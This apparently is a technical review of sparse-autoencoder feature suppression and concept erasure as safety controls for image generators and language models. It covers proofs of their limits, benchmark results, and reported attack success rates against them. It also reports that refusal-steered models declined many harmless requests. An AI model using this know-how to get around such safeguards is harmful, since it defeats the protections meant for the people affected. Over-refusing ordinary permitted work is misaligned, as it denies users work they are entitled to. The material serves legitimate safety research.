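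Cui, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the best SAE recovers all the true features if they are extremely sparse, meaning that two are almost never active at once. A photograph of a person fits this condition poorly, because it contains skin, a face, a pose and a background together.

These theorems are about simplified SAEs, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that the theorems rest on specific assumptions about the data. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is still poorly understood whether the dictionaries engineers train in practice allow unique recovery of the feature values.

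Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a dictionary can reach zero error on an approximate version of the reconstruction loss without recovering any true features. They also built an artificial test to satisfy the theory's assumptions, with 1,000 known features packed into 768 dimensions. One of the better SAE designs, which keeps only its largest feature values, recovered about 85% of the features. A plain ReLU SAE recovered none closely enough to count.

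The same theory explains feature absorption, in which one feature takes over a special case and leaves a gap in a more general feature. In the paper's example, a "dog" feature responds to every breed except border collies, which have their own feature. A "nudity" feature could similarly miss, say, nudes in the style of oil paintings. An inspector who looked only at the pictures that most activated the feature would have no reason to suspect the gap.

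### A proof that covers every linear readout

The company could remove the readout direction itself instead of using the dictionary. In the three-number example, setting the first number to zero makes that readout zero for every picture. But another weighted sum might still detect nudity from the other two numbers.

*LEACE* (2023) solves this problem for all linear readouts. The method starts from activations labelled as having the concept or not. Its central theorem is that no linear readout can predict the label better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same in both groups. Equal averages are enough because, for any convex loss (the usual kind), a linear readout can't do better on the real activations than it would if each were replaced by its group's average. When the averages are equal, that replacement makes all the activations identical, so the readout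 can only make a constant guess.

All that remains is to make the averages equal with as small a change as possible. LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction in which the two averages differ, and undoes the rescaling:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $W$ does the rescaling, $W^{+}$ undoes it, and $P$ projects onto the direction to be removed. Among all linear edits that achieve the goal (with a constant shift allowed), this one changes the activations least on average. This edit can do little damage. After LEACE removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, a classifier could name the person's profession 77.3% of the time, compared with 79.3% before.

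This is a much stronger result than anything provable about a feature held at zero, but the next layer of a neural network is not a linear readout. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and that forbidden pictures give $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ equally often, while permitted ones give $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. Both groups average $(0, 0)$, so LEACE finds nothing to remove. Yet two ordinary neurons can compute

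$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

which is 2 for every forbidden picture and 0 for every permitted one.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for real images by applying LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity photographs, removing one attribute at a time. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random picture with the attribute above a random picture without it, so 0.5 is guessing. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear detector scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new pictures, linear detectors scored between 0.538 and 0.554, because the average representations with and without the attribute no longer matched exactly. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Almost any detector more complex than a weighted sum could still find the attribute, and an image generator's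 later layers are far more complex than those small networks.

They also prove a limit that applies even to linear readouts. Suppose nudity is more common in beach pictures than in others, and the company wants the model to keep a linear signal for beaches. The averages for nude and clothed pictures can then match overall only if a difference within the beach pictures, or within the rest, cancels out the difference due to beaches. So nudity remains linearly readable within at least one of those groups. He and colleagues saw the practical effect of this kind of overlap in chest X-rays, where they used LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. A linear detector's score for collapsed lungs, which often occur in patients with such tubes, fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

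Removing a concept is also harder when it shares a direction with something useful. If two concepts have exactly opposite directions, no linear edit can delete one and keep the other. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that when the directions nearly coincide, an edit can separate them exactly only by greatly amplifying some activations. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the amplification is at least sevenfold. In small test networks, they trained an output to stop indicating a feature until its score was no better than guessing (0.505). Restoring only the output's bias, a single number, raised the score to 0.815, so an output that no longer indicates a feature is weak evidence that the network has lost it.

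Engineers can apply LEACE at every layer in turn, which its developers call concept scrubbing. Each layer's input then contains no linearly readable trace of the concept on the fitting data, but the layer can still use nonlinear traces. Scrubbing can also worsen the model's predictions. When the developers removed information about parts of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The developers conjecture that preventing every nonlinear method from recovering a concept, without badly damaging the activations, is intractable unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

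### When two requests have the same features

Better erasure would not help with a policy that depends on information the features don't contain. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, offer a way to measure this limitation. They study a controller that reads selected SAE features to decide whether a language model should assist, refuse or ask for clarification. This differs from suppression, but the same limitation applies to any control that acts on features alone. If two requests produce identical feature values, the control must treat them identically or choose at random with the same odds for each.

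People or other models score every possible response, which gives each decision a loss between 0 and 1. Li and Shen then compare four average losses, which they call risks:

- the lowest achievable with full knowledge of the situation, the policy and the evidence
- the lowest achievable by any rule that sees only the controller's input
- the lowest achievable by a restricted family of such rules
- the loss of the rule that was actually fitted.

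With 16 features from the language model Qwen2.5, the four values were 0.338, 0.398, 0.444 and 0.466. The difference between the first two, 0.060, is the information gap. A more flexible rule can reduce the second difference, and better training can reduce the third, but only changing the information the controller receives can reduce the information gap.

Two requests to another model, SmolLM2, show where the gap comes from. One was for help with an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other was for fabricated supporting documents. Both fell under the same policy and produced the same values for the two on/off features available to the controller.

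| Request | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate help | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Mean | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With full information, the controller would assist with the first and refuse the second, for a mean loss of 0.050. If it must make the same choice for both, its best option is to refuse, which raises the mean loss to 0.3125. Li and Shen picked this pair after seeing the data, so the pair illustrates the problem but doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

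In a broader test, two people rated SmolLM2's responses in 96 situations from policy areas not used to choose the features. Even with the policy text supplied, the information gaps were 0.1166 and 0.1082 for two separately trained SAEs. In an earlier set of 80 situations, which included areas used to choose the features, the gaps were 0.0345 and 0.0353. The losses combine safety with usefulness and other qualities, so a gap of 0.1166 does not mean that 11.66% of responses were unsafe.

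Two features are very few, and many of the gaps disappeared when the controller had access to more of them (up to 64). But once every test situation has its own unique pattern of features, a rule can get them all right by memorising the answer for each, which gives no guarantee for the next request.

### Why consent is not a feature

Some policies could not be enforced by suppressing any number of features. Suppose two people upload the same photograph to an image service with the same instruction. One is the woman in the photograph, and the other is a former partner acting without her consent. If the service starts from the same noise for both requests, every activation in the model is identical, so no SAE, linear readout or neural network that reads those activations can distinguish the two requests.

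If 900 of 1,000 such requests come with consent and 100 do not, a control inside the model can block them all and lose 900 lawful pictures, or allow them all and produce 100 forbidden ones. Blocking some at random only trades one kind of error for the other. Someone who knew which requests had consent could avoid both kinds.

The user could type "she has agreed to this", and the model may well have a feature for such statements. But that feature would represent only the claim, and the former partner can type the same words. The company would have to establish consent outside the model, for example by checking the identity of the person depicted and recording their consent. With that record, ordinary code can apply the rule before the model runs, and the feature control adds nothing to the decision.

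The same applies to any rule about authorisation. A request to break into a computer network can have the same wording whether or not the network's owner has authorised the break-in.

The problem is less serious for the EU ban, because the ban doesn't require providers to offer intimate pictures of consenting people. A provider can therefore block all intimate pictures of identifiable people without determining whether they consented. It still has to determine what the picture shows and who might recognise the person, which is hard. A service that exists to serve consenting adults can't block all such pictures.

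### What a clean test can prove

Since proofs about activations don't reach the picture, the company has to test its outputs. Suppose it generates $n$ pictures from randomly chosen requests and finds no forbidden ones. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

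$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean test pictures, the company can therefore claim a failure rate of no more than about 0.3%. If its service makes 10 million pictures a day, the test can't rule out 30,000 forbidden pictures a day, though the real number may be far lower and could be zero. To bring the limit down to one a day, the company would need 30 million clean test pictures, which is three days of its output.

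Even this limit assumes that the judge never misses a forbidden picture. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the limit after 1,000 apparently clean pictures rises to 37,500 forbidden pictures a day. The limit also holds only if the test requests are drawn independently from the same mix that real users send, and if the service does not change after the test.

An adversary breaks the assumption about the mix of requests. The failure rate $p$ is an average over requests, weighted by how often each one occurs, but an attacker looks for the rare requests that fail and sends only those. Suppose one request in a million produces a forbidden picture. A test of 1,000 random requests will almost certainly find no failures, and in ordinary use the service will produce about ten forbidden pictures a day. If someone posts one of the working requests on a forum and people send it 50,000 times, the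 service may produce 50,000 forbidden pictures, even though the original test was sound. Li and Shen note that the same is true of their own measure, since a rare situation can defeat a guarantee meant to hold everywhere while barely affecting the average loss.

The company can still get a bound if it limits the claim to one specific attack. If it runs one automated attack program 1,000 times, independently, and every run fails, that program succeeds in at most about 0.3% of runs. This bound doesn't apply to a different program or to a person with a new idea. Even against the same program, it offers weaker protection than it seems to, because an attacker who succeeds in 0.3% of runs and tries 1,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture.

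## Experiments that suppress features in image generators

The evidence for feature suppression in image generators comes from experiments, because there is no formal proof that it works. Researchers take a model that readily draws some unwanted thing, rerun the same prompts with suppression on, and count how often the thing still appears. Careful experimenters also count the pictures of permitted things that now come out wrong. Most of this work uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, image models from 2022.

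### How SAeUron finds and suppresses a feature

Cywiński and Deja released SAeUron in January 2025, and several later methods borrow from it. In Stable Diffusion's denoising network, the prompt influences the picture through a series of cross-attention blocks. To decide where to put the SAE, Cywiński and Deja disabled these blocks one at a time. Disabling one late block removed almost all of the pictures' artistic style, and disabling the block just before it did the most damage to objects. They trained a separate SAE with 20,480 features on the output of each of these two blocks.

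To find the features that belong to a concept $c$, they ran the model on prompts with and without the concept, and scored each feature $i$ separately at each denoising step $t$:

$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu_c(i,t)}{\sum_j \mu_c(j,t) + \delta} - \frac{\mu_{\neg c}(i,t)}{\sum_j \mu_{\neg c}(j,t) + \delta}$$

Here $\mu_c(i,t)$ is the feature's average value when the concept is present, $\mu_{\neg c}(i,t)$ is its average when the concept is absent, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity at that step. A feature that is equally active in every picture therefore scores about zero, and a high score means the feature's share is much larger when the concept is present.

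The list includes only features that score above a chosen percentile. For styles, the cutoff is the 99.999th percentile, which leaves one feature per denoising step. Cywiński and Deja tuned the cutoff separately for each object, which left 1.9 features on average. An inspector could read such a list in a minute, although it can change from one step to the next.

The edit itself is

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} \gamma_c\,\mu_c(i,t)\,z_i & \text{if } z_i > \mu(i,t) \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

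where $\gamma_c$ is a negative multiplier and $\mu(i,t)$ is the feature's average over all the validation data. Suppose $\gamma_c$ is −5, the feature averages 0.4 when the concept is present, and its value on some patch is 2. The code changes the 2 to −4. The condition leaves a feature alone wherever its value is no higher than average, so patches with no sign of the concept escape the edit. The code then adds back the reconstruction residual, which holds 18% of the variance for the object SAE and 20% for the style SAE.

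A multiplier of −1 worked for every style, but objects needed individually tuned multipliers, from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats. A company that used this method for a long list of forbidden things would have to find, justify and record a setting for each one.

### What SAeUron removed and what it damaged

The main test was *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark with 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. It includes a copy of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on those styles and objects, and classifiers fine-tuned to recognise them. Researchers remove one style or object at a time, using prompts of the form "An image of {object} in {style} style". The removal rate is how often the classifier fails to recognise the target in pictures whose prompts name it. Two other rates measure damage to the remaining concepts. One is how often the classifier still recognises other concepts of the same kind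 as the target, and the other is how often it recognises concepts of the other kind (objects, when the target is a style).

| Target and method | Target removed | Same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles, SAeUron | 96.76% | 98.70% | 98.10% |
| Styles, SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% |
| Objects, SAeUron | 84.23% | 90.05% | 76.78% |
| Objects, SalUn | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |
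| Objects, UCE | 94.31% | 39.35% | 34.67% |

SalUn and UCE both edit the model's weights. For styles, SAeUron had the best overall result of the ten methods that Cywiński and Deja compared. For objects, it came second to SalUn, which did better on all three measures. With SAeUron running, the classifier still found the forbidden object in about one picture in six and failed to recognise the style in almost a quarter of the pictures used to test for it. UCE removed the most objects but also spoiled most of the permitted ones, so a removal rate means little without the other two columns.

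Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron increases running time by 10% and takes 0.2 GB of storage, compared with 4 GB for SalUn. The same SAE can serve many concepts.

But the method works much less well on concepts that were missing from the SAE's training data. The benchmark's 20 objects and 50 styles all appeared in the prompts used to train the SAEs. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, it removed 99.76% of those styles and 51% of the rest. This is a serious limitation for child abuse material, because training an SAE on it would mean running the model on prompts that ask for it, which may itself be illegal.

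Another of their checks suggests that features outside the list also carry the concept. They tried to identify the object in a picture from SAE features alone. This worked well with the listed features, but it also worked much better than guessing with the same number of randomly chosen features. So a good deal of information about the object remains after the method edits one or two features, and later layers might use it.

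Cywiński and Deja also attacked their own method, SAeUron, with UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box program that searches for wording to bring back a removed concept. The attack barely affected style removal but sharply reduced the score for object removal. They attribute most of that drop to the classifier. SAeUron often removes an object without putting anything in its place, and the classifier must still output some label, so it guesses. The attack checked the classifier's answer in each of 40 rounds. A classifier that guessed at random among 20 objects would name the target at least once in 40 independent tries 87% of the time, so this explanation could account for a large drop. A separate measure of how closely the pictures matched the object's name rose only from 0.2329 to 0.2403 after successful attacks, which also supports the explanation.

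### Acting on the prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, intervene earlier, in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into the numbers that guide every denoising step. They write a short description of the unwanted concept (for nudity, a list of words such as "naked" and "topless"), encode it with an SAE, and add the decoded result to the user's prompt with a negative weight:

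$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(\lambda\, z_C)$$

Here $x$ is the encoded prompt, $z_C$ is the list of feature values for the description, and $\lambda$ is the strength. The SAE never processes the user's prompt, so this method doesn't hold any feature at a set value. It shifts every encoded prompt by the same amount in the same direction, whether or not the user asked for nudity. Kim and Ghadiyaram also remove the limit that keeps only the 32 most active features, because it discards useful information. The shift may therefore combine many features, which would leave an inspector without a short list to review.

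They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts likely to produce inappropriate images. The share of pictures in which the detector NudeNet found nudity fell from 17.8% (about 840 pictures) to 0.36% (17 pictures). On four sets of adversarial prompts, the average fell from 87.05% to 4.28%. (The 87.05% looks like a slip, since the four figures behind it average 88.05%.) Steering did little harm to permitted pictures. When 22 volunteers compared safe pictures made with and without steering, they chose the steered one 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%.

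These figures make the method look better than it is. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on the I2P prompts themselves, and used the layer, dictionary size and strength that gave the lowest rate on I2P. They also used a strength of −0.5 for I2P and −0.7 for the adversarial sets, but a live service has to choose one strength without knowing who is attacking it. In the same table, the weight-editing method MACE averages 1.68% on the adversarial sets, less than half the rate of Concept Steerers, though MACE's pictures match their prompts less well.

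The adversarial prompts also came from earlier work by other researchers, who had written some of them by attacking different safeguards, so the 4.28% measures how well old attacks carry over to this method. An attacker who can adapt to the safeguard may succeed far more often. For example, MACE let through 2.82% of the ready-made UnlearnDiffAtk prompts, but *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives a success rate of 66.90% for the UnlearnDiffAtk program against MACE.

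Tian and colleagues also put their own SAE in the text encoder, but they suppress features only when the SAE reconstructs the prompt's activations with a small error, because it reconstructs prompts about the targets well. Otherwise, the original activation passes through unchanged. This spares permitted pictures. With 50 celebrities suppressed, a face-recognition program found none of them, and it recognised 100 other celebrities exactly as often (89.12%) as in pictures from the unmodified model. The attack program succeeded in 12.61% of attempts to recover nudity. However, the control depends on the reconstruction error to classify prompts, and a prompt about a target that is misclassified gets no suppression.

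### Teaching the SAE which feature to use

The SAEs in SAeUron learn without labels, and they often spread one concept over several features. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) fix this by continuing the training with labels taken from the prompts. They assign each of the benchmark's 70 concepts to the feature that already scores highest for it, and penalise the SAE whenever the concept is present but that feature is weak. A second penalty discourages object features and style features from rising and falling together.

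In SAeUron, the top-scoring feature for flowers scores 0.0166, meaning that its share of all activity is less than two percentage points higher when flowers are present. The labelled training raises the top score to 0.0404. Removal also improves. On UnlearnCanvas objects, Cassano and colleagues removed 94.65% of targets and kept 91.39% of other objects and 88.48% of styles. When they reran SAeUron, it removed 87.16% of targets and kept 85.57% of other objects and 74.14% of styles. SalUn still has the better average for objects, because it does so little damage to the content that should be kept.

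With one feature per concept, an engineer tunes only the multiplier, which takes 7 trial settings instead of 210. Using labels makes each training step more than five times slower, but generating a picture takes no longer than with SAeUron. SAeUron's overhead measured 2.56%, well below the 10% that its developers report. A list entry such as "feature 11979 is flowers" is also much more useful to an auditor than a set of features that changes from one generation step to the next.

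The labels don't fully separate similar concepts, though. At 10 denoising steps, cats and dogs share the same most active feature in both SAeUron and the main version of SAEmnesia. Removing more concepts also does more damage to the content that should remain. When Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects together, removal was 92.4%, but the classifiers recognised only 60.9% of what should have remained. SAeUron did worse on both, at 64% and 48.4%. A real content policy may well need more than nine entries. For styles missing from the labelled training, removal was 53.07%, hardly better than SAeUron's 50.69%.

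Under the white-box attack, SAEmnesia's removal rate for objects fell from 97.6% to 57.5%, and SAeUron's fell from 83.7% to 34.2%. Some of these losses probably result from the same classifier guesses that Cywiński and Deja describe. Under Ring-A-Bell, a black-box attack, SAEmnesia's rate fell by only 0.5 percentage points and SAeUron's by 2.5.

Nudity was harder to capture in one feature. On I2P, the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 743 NudeNet detections. Suppressing a single SAEmnesia feature left 47, while SAeUron left 18 by suppressing 205 features. SAEmnesia left 9 when it suppressed two features with a multiplier of −600. That multiplier is very large, and the paper reports the same image-quality scores for both SAEmnesia settings, so it is hard to tell how the stronger one affects permitted images.

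### Writing the suppression into the weights

Anyone who downloads a model can leave the suppression code out, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, published in August, regard this as the main weakness of earlier SAE methods. They use an SAE only while editing the model's weights. For nudity they pick seven features that are strong and persistent with nude prompts but not with otherwise identical clothed ones. Then they fine-tune the model for 100 steps to reduce

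$$\underset{i \in S}{\text{mean}}\; z_i^2 \;+\; \lambda\; \underset{i \notin S}{\text{mean}}\; (z_i - z_i^{\text{orig}})^2$$

The first term pushes the chosen features towards zero, and the second keeps every other feature close to its value in the original model. The SAE is discarded afterwards, so the edited model runs at its normal speed.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, suppressing features cut NudeNet detections on I2P from 582 to 6 and the average success rate of three attacks from 96.52% to 5.63%. Most of the remaining successes came from UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeded 16.10% of the time. STEREO, a weight-editing method that doesn't use an SAE, did slightly better against that attack (15.25%) but damaged permitted pictures more. MACE failed in 73.73% of cases.

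Jiang and colleagues also ran two controls that are more informative about features than their main results. In one, they set $\lambda$ to zero, which removed the protection for other features. Nudity detections and successful attacks all fell to zero, which is perfect removal by the nudity test's standards. But the model drew too badly to be useful as a product, and its score for matching prompts dropped from 26.63 to 16.64.

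In the other control, they fine-tuned the model against seven randomly chosen features. Detections rose slightly, to 619, so the choice of features clearly matters for ordinary prompts. But the success rate of MMA, a black-box attack, still fell from 965 in 1,000 to 470 in 1,000. About half of the protection against that attack may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from targeting nudity features.

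They also tested plain run-time suppression by setting features to zero in the original model. Zeroing three features associated with breasts cut breast detections from 283 to 7. It also cut armpit detections from 115 to 38 and belly detections from 132 to 52, so the effects of even well-labelled features overlap a good deal.

PEAK lacks some of the advantages that suppression offers an auditor. Nobody can switch its edit off in the finished model, although an auditor who has both the original and edited weights can compare them. Further training could also undo the edit. The attacks that Jiang and colleagues report all work through prompts, so they don't show whether someone who downloads the model could train nudity back in. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* uses SAEs to look for concepts that survive in weight-edited models such as MACE.

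### Results on newer image models

Cassano and colleagues tested SAEmnesia on SDXL-Turbo, a faster and more recent relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It removed 63.63% of target objects but kept only 45.15% of the others, while an SAE trained without labels removed 13.92% and kept 85.55%. They call the results preliminary and note that the benchmark's classifiers, which were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, may misclassify images from another model. But their table lists 100% recognition for the unmodified SDXL-Turbo. If they measured that figure rather than assumed it, the classifiers work on SDXL-Turbo's images, and suppression caused most of the loss of other objects.

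Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, had much better results with nudity on the full SDXL 1.0. As this model generates an image, concepts are strongest in early blocks at first and in later blocks afterwards. Lei and Yao therefore trained a single dictionary for four blocks and all 50 denoising steps, and suppressed ten features in each block. On 142 I2P prompts, NudeNet flagged 59 pictures from the unmodified SDXL, 37 with UCE, 16 with the best earlier weight-editing method, and one with SharedSAE. In a separate set of 139 cases that NudeNet had flagged without suppression, one was still flagged with SharedSAE.

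These tests are small, so one failure in 142 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of almost 4%. The dictionary also leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, twice as much as SAeUron's dictionary does on the older model. When Lei and Yao traced features after suppression, they found that some concepts had been replaced by others and that traces of erased concepts remained.

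FLUX and most recent video generators use a transformer in place of the older denoising network. Kim and Ghadiyaram, as well as Jiang and colleagues, show only example pictures for FLUX, which can't establish how often suppression works. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements for FLUX.1 and two video generators, CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo. Its SAE has separate parts for the background and the unwanted concept. During training, masks mark the image regions that contain the concept. At run time, the method edits only the regions where the concept's features are active. Wang, Li and colleagues report 34.5% better erasure than the strongest rival, with less change to the rest of the video. This suggests that the approach can work on transformers if engineers redesign the SAE for them.

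These experiments don't closely match the image company's problem. They all start from text, while the company's users can also upload photographs. Tian and colleagues and Wang and colleagues suppress identities, but only those of celebrities the model knows by name. The person in an uploaded photograph is often a classmate or coworker who was never in the training data, so the model may have no feature for that person.

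### The claims these numbers can support

The experiments best support claims about tested outputs, but even those depend heavily on which paper's measurements are used. SAEmnesia and PEAK both start from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and use the I2P prompts and NudeNet with a confidence threshold of 0.6, yet the unmodified model produces 743 detections in one paper and 582 in the other, more than a fifth fewer. Kim and Ghadiyaram use a threshold of 0.45, at which NudeNet flags nudity more readily, so their rates aren't comparable with those in either paper.

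NudeNet also doesn't measure compliance with the company's policy. In the PEAK baseline, 264 of the 582 detections are feet, armpits and bellies. The one picture still flagged after SharedSAE was applied showed a foot, so the method may have had no failures under the EU ban. But a method can also improve its score by covering bare arms. A low total can also hide a rise in one category. Tian and colleagues cut total detections to 18, fewer than any other method in their table, but ten of those were male genitals, compared with seven for the unmodified model.

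UnlearnCanvas has the opposite weakness, because it counts a target as removed whenever the classifier fails to recognise it, even if the picture is blank. Cassano and colleagues found that one training setting made their model produce completely white images, which would score well on removal. A removal rate of 84% or 97% also depends on the accuracy of the classifier, which is itself a neural network and makes errors. A regulator who distrusts output classifiers would have to distrust these figures too, or have people check a sample of the pictures.

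Comparing images generated with and without suppression shows that the chosen features causally affect the output, and PEAK's random-feature control makes that conclusion fairly secure for nudity. These comparisons can't show that a live service actually applies the suppression, because the researchers ran the code themselves and didn't need to prove that they had.

An internal-state claim would need different wording for each method. SAeUron changes strong feature activations to negative numbers that depend on the picture and leaves weak ones unchanged. A company using it could truthfully say that it had applied this rule at every step, but not that the nudity feature was at zero. With Concept Steerers, the company could say only that it had added a certain vector. PEAK runs no SAE, so an auditor would have to attach one to find out whether the features are inactive.

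These papers mostly count against the adversarial claim. An attack program with white-box access recovered the concept from every method tested against it. Its success rate ranged from 12.61% to more than half of attempts, depending on the method and on how many apparent successes were classifier guesses. The black-box results are better. PEAK had no failures in 285 Ring-A-Bell attempts, which puts that attack's success rate below about 1%. All of these tests come from people presenting a new defence, and independent red teams have often broken concept erasure methods that did well in their developers' tests.

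## Experiments that steer features in language models

A provider of a text model can suppress the features for a forbidden subject, much as it would in an image generator. Most chat models have also learned to refuse some requests, so the provider can look for features that are active during a refusal and amplify them. Researchers call both methods feature steering.

Suppression requires listing the features for every forbidden subject, while a refusal feature may cover subjects that nobody thought to list. But amplifying the refusal feature can make the model refuse harmless requests, and it depends on the model having already learned to refuse.

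The provider can intervene at one layer or several, and on every token or only when a trigger fires. Turning a feature up uses the same edit as suppressing it, but sets its value to a high number instead of zero. If the provider holds a refusal feature at 12 on every token and its original value on one token is 3, the code adds nine times the feature's direction at that token. It does this whether or not the request is harmful. With a trigger, the code makes the edit only when a feature for the forbidden subject is active or a separate classifier flags the prompt. The edit then doesn't apply to most harmless requests, or to any harmful request that the trigger misses.

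### The cost of turning up refusal in 2024

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had a lot of safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on its sixth layer. When the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They tested candidates on 250 prompts, chose feature 22373 because it raised refusals most consistently, and held its activation at 10 or 12.

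| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Exam questions (MMLU) | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

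The first and third columns use prompts from Wild Guard, a benchmark that includes single-turn jailbreaks. The second column shows how often Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, succeeded across five topics. None of these tests used an attacker with access to the features.

Steering one feature, found with a single prompt, meaningfully protected the model against both kinds of attack. But at the stronger setting, the model refused about two thirds of the harmless prompts, and its exam score fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing.

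The steered model lost exam marks by answering wrongly, and it picked option C far more often than the others. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused a benchmark question. Turning up an unrelated feature for Western philosophy could do even more damage. The harm therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, a milder setting also raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts, from 59.8% to 80.0%, and lowered the exam score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

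The system prompt, a few written instructions placed before the conversation, stopped more of the multi-turn attacks on average than steering the feature did, and it barely lowered the model's exam marks. But it did worse on the Molotov topic, where attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time with the system prompt and 45.5% with the feature at 12.

### Suppressing a hazardous subject

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, instead tried suppressing features to make two small Gemma models from Google stop answering multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. That left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model.

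They began with a feature that responds to text about natural selection and adaptation. On a question where the feature was active, setting it to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. The answer changed only at strongly negative values, and at around −20 the model was just as confident in a wrong answer. This is a problem for any policy document that promises to "switch off" a subject, because setting the related feature to zero may not change the model's answers.

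Their code set a feature to the negative value only on tokens where that feature was already active. Doing this with 10 to 20 features removed a large share of the newer model's correct answers. It hurt performance on unrelated exam questions more than RMU, an existing fine-tuning method for the same purpose, but did less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary web text.

Farrell and colleagues then kept the triggers but pushed the activations in randomly chosen directions. In the newer model, the method became much less effective, so the biology directions mattered. In the older model, random directions worked about as well as the biology directions. There, the SAE may have mainly detected biology questions, while the push merely disrupted whatever came next. An auditor who saw only the drop in correct answers couldn't tell whether it depended on the biology directions or whether random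 ones would have worked about as well.

A steered model that gives a confident wrong answer is also worse than one that refuses, because a student with an innocent question gets no warning that the answer is wrong. And the method leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still contains the knowledge and someone may be able to recover it.

### Choosing features by their results

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, score a model's responses to a set of prompts. In a safety test, a response succeeds if it refuses a harmful request. They then measure how strongly each feature's activity correlates with success, and take the best feature from each layer except the first. While the model writes, the code adds each chosen feature's direction, multiplied by the feature's average value in successful responses.

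Steering features raised Gemma-2 2B's refusals of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark from 46.6% to 73.8%, averaged over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training, refusals rose only from 0.7% to 17.9%, apparently because the model had little refusal behaviour to amplify. The test used plain harmful requests and did not include attackers who adapted to the defence.

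Cho and colleagues' own figures suggest that over-refusal is not low, though they describe it that way. In one run, they varied the steering strength and tested 169 prompts from the XSTest benchmark that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
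| Half | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| Normal | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| Double | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At normal strength, the model refused 37 harmless requests, up from 4. Exam scores hardly moved, a clear improvement on the 2024 result. The paper also reports a gain of 3.3 points on the same exam, but from features chosen to improve exam answers. At double strength, the model broke down and refused far fewer harmful requests than it did without steering, so a regulator can't assume that stronger steering is safer.

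They also tried subtracting features associated with failure, which is closer to suppression. Subtracting one feature left the HarmBench refusal rate at 44.6%, and subtracting one per layer raised it only to 47.9%. On one test of social bias, subtracting one feature per layer cut accuracy from 75.4% to 12.2%.

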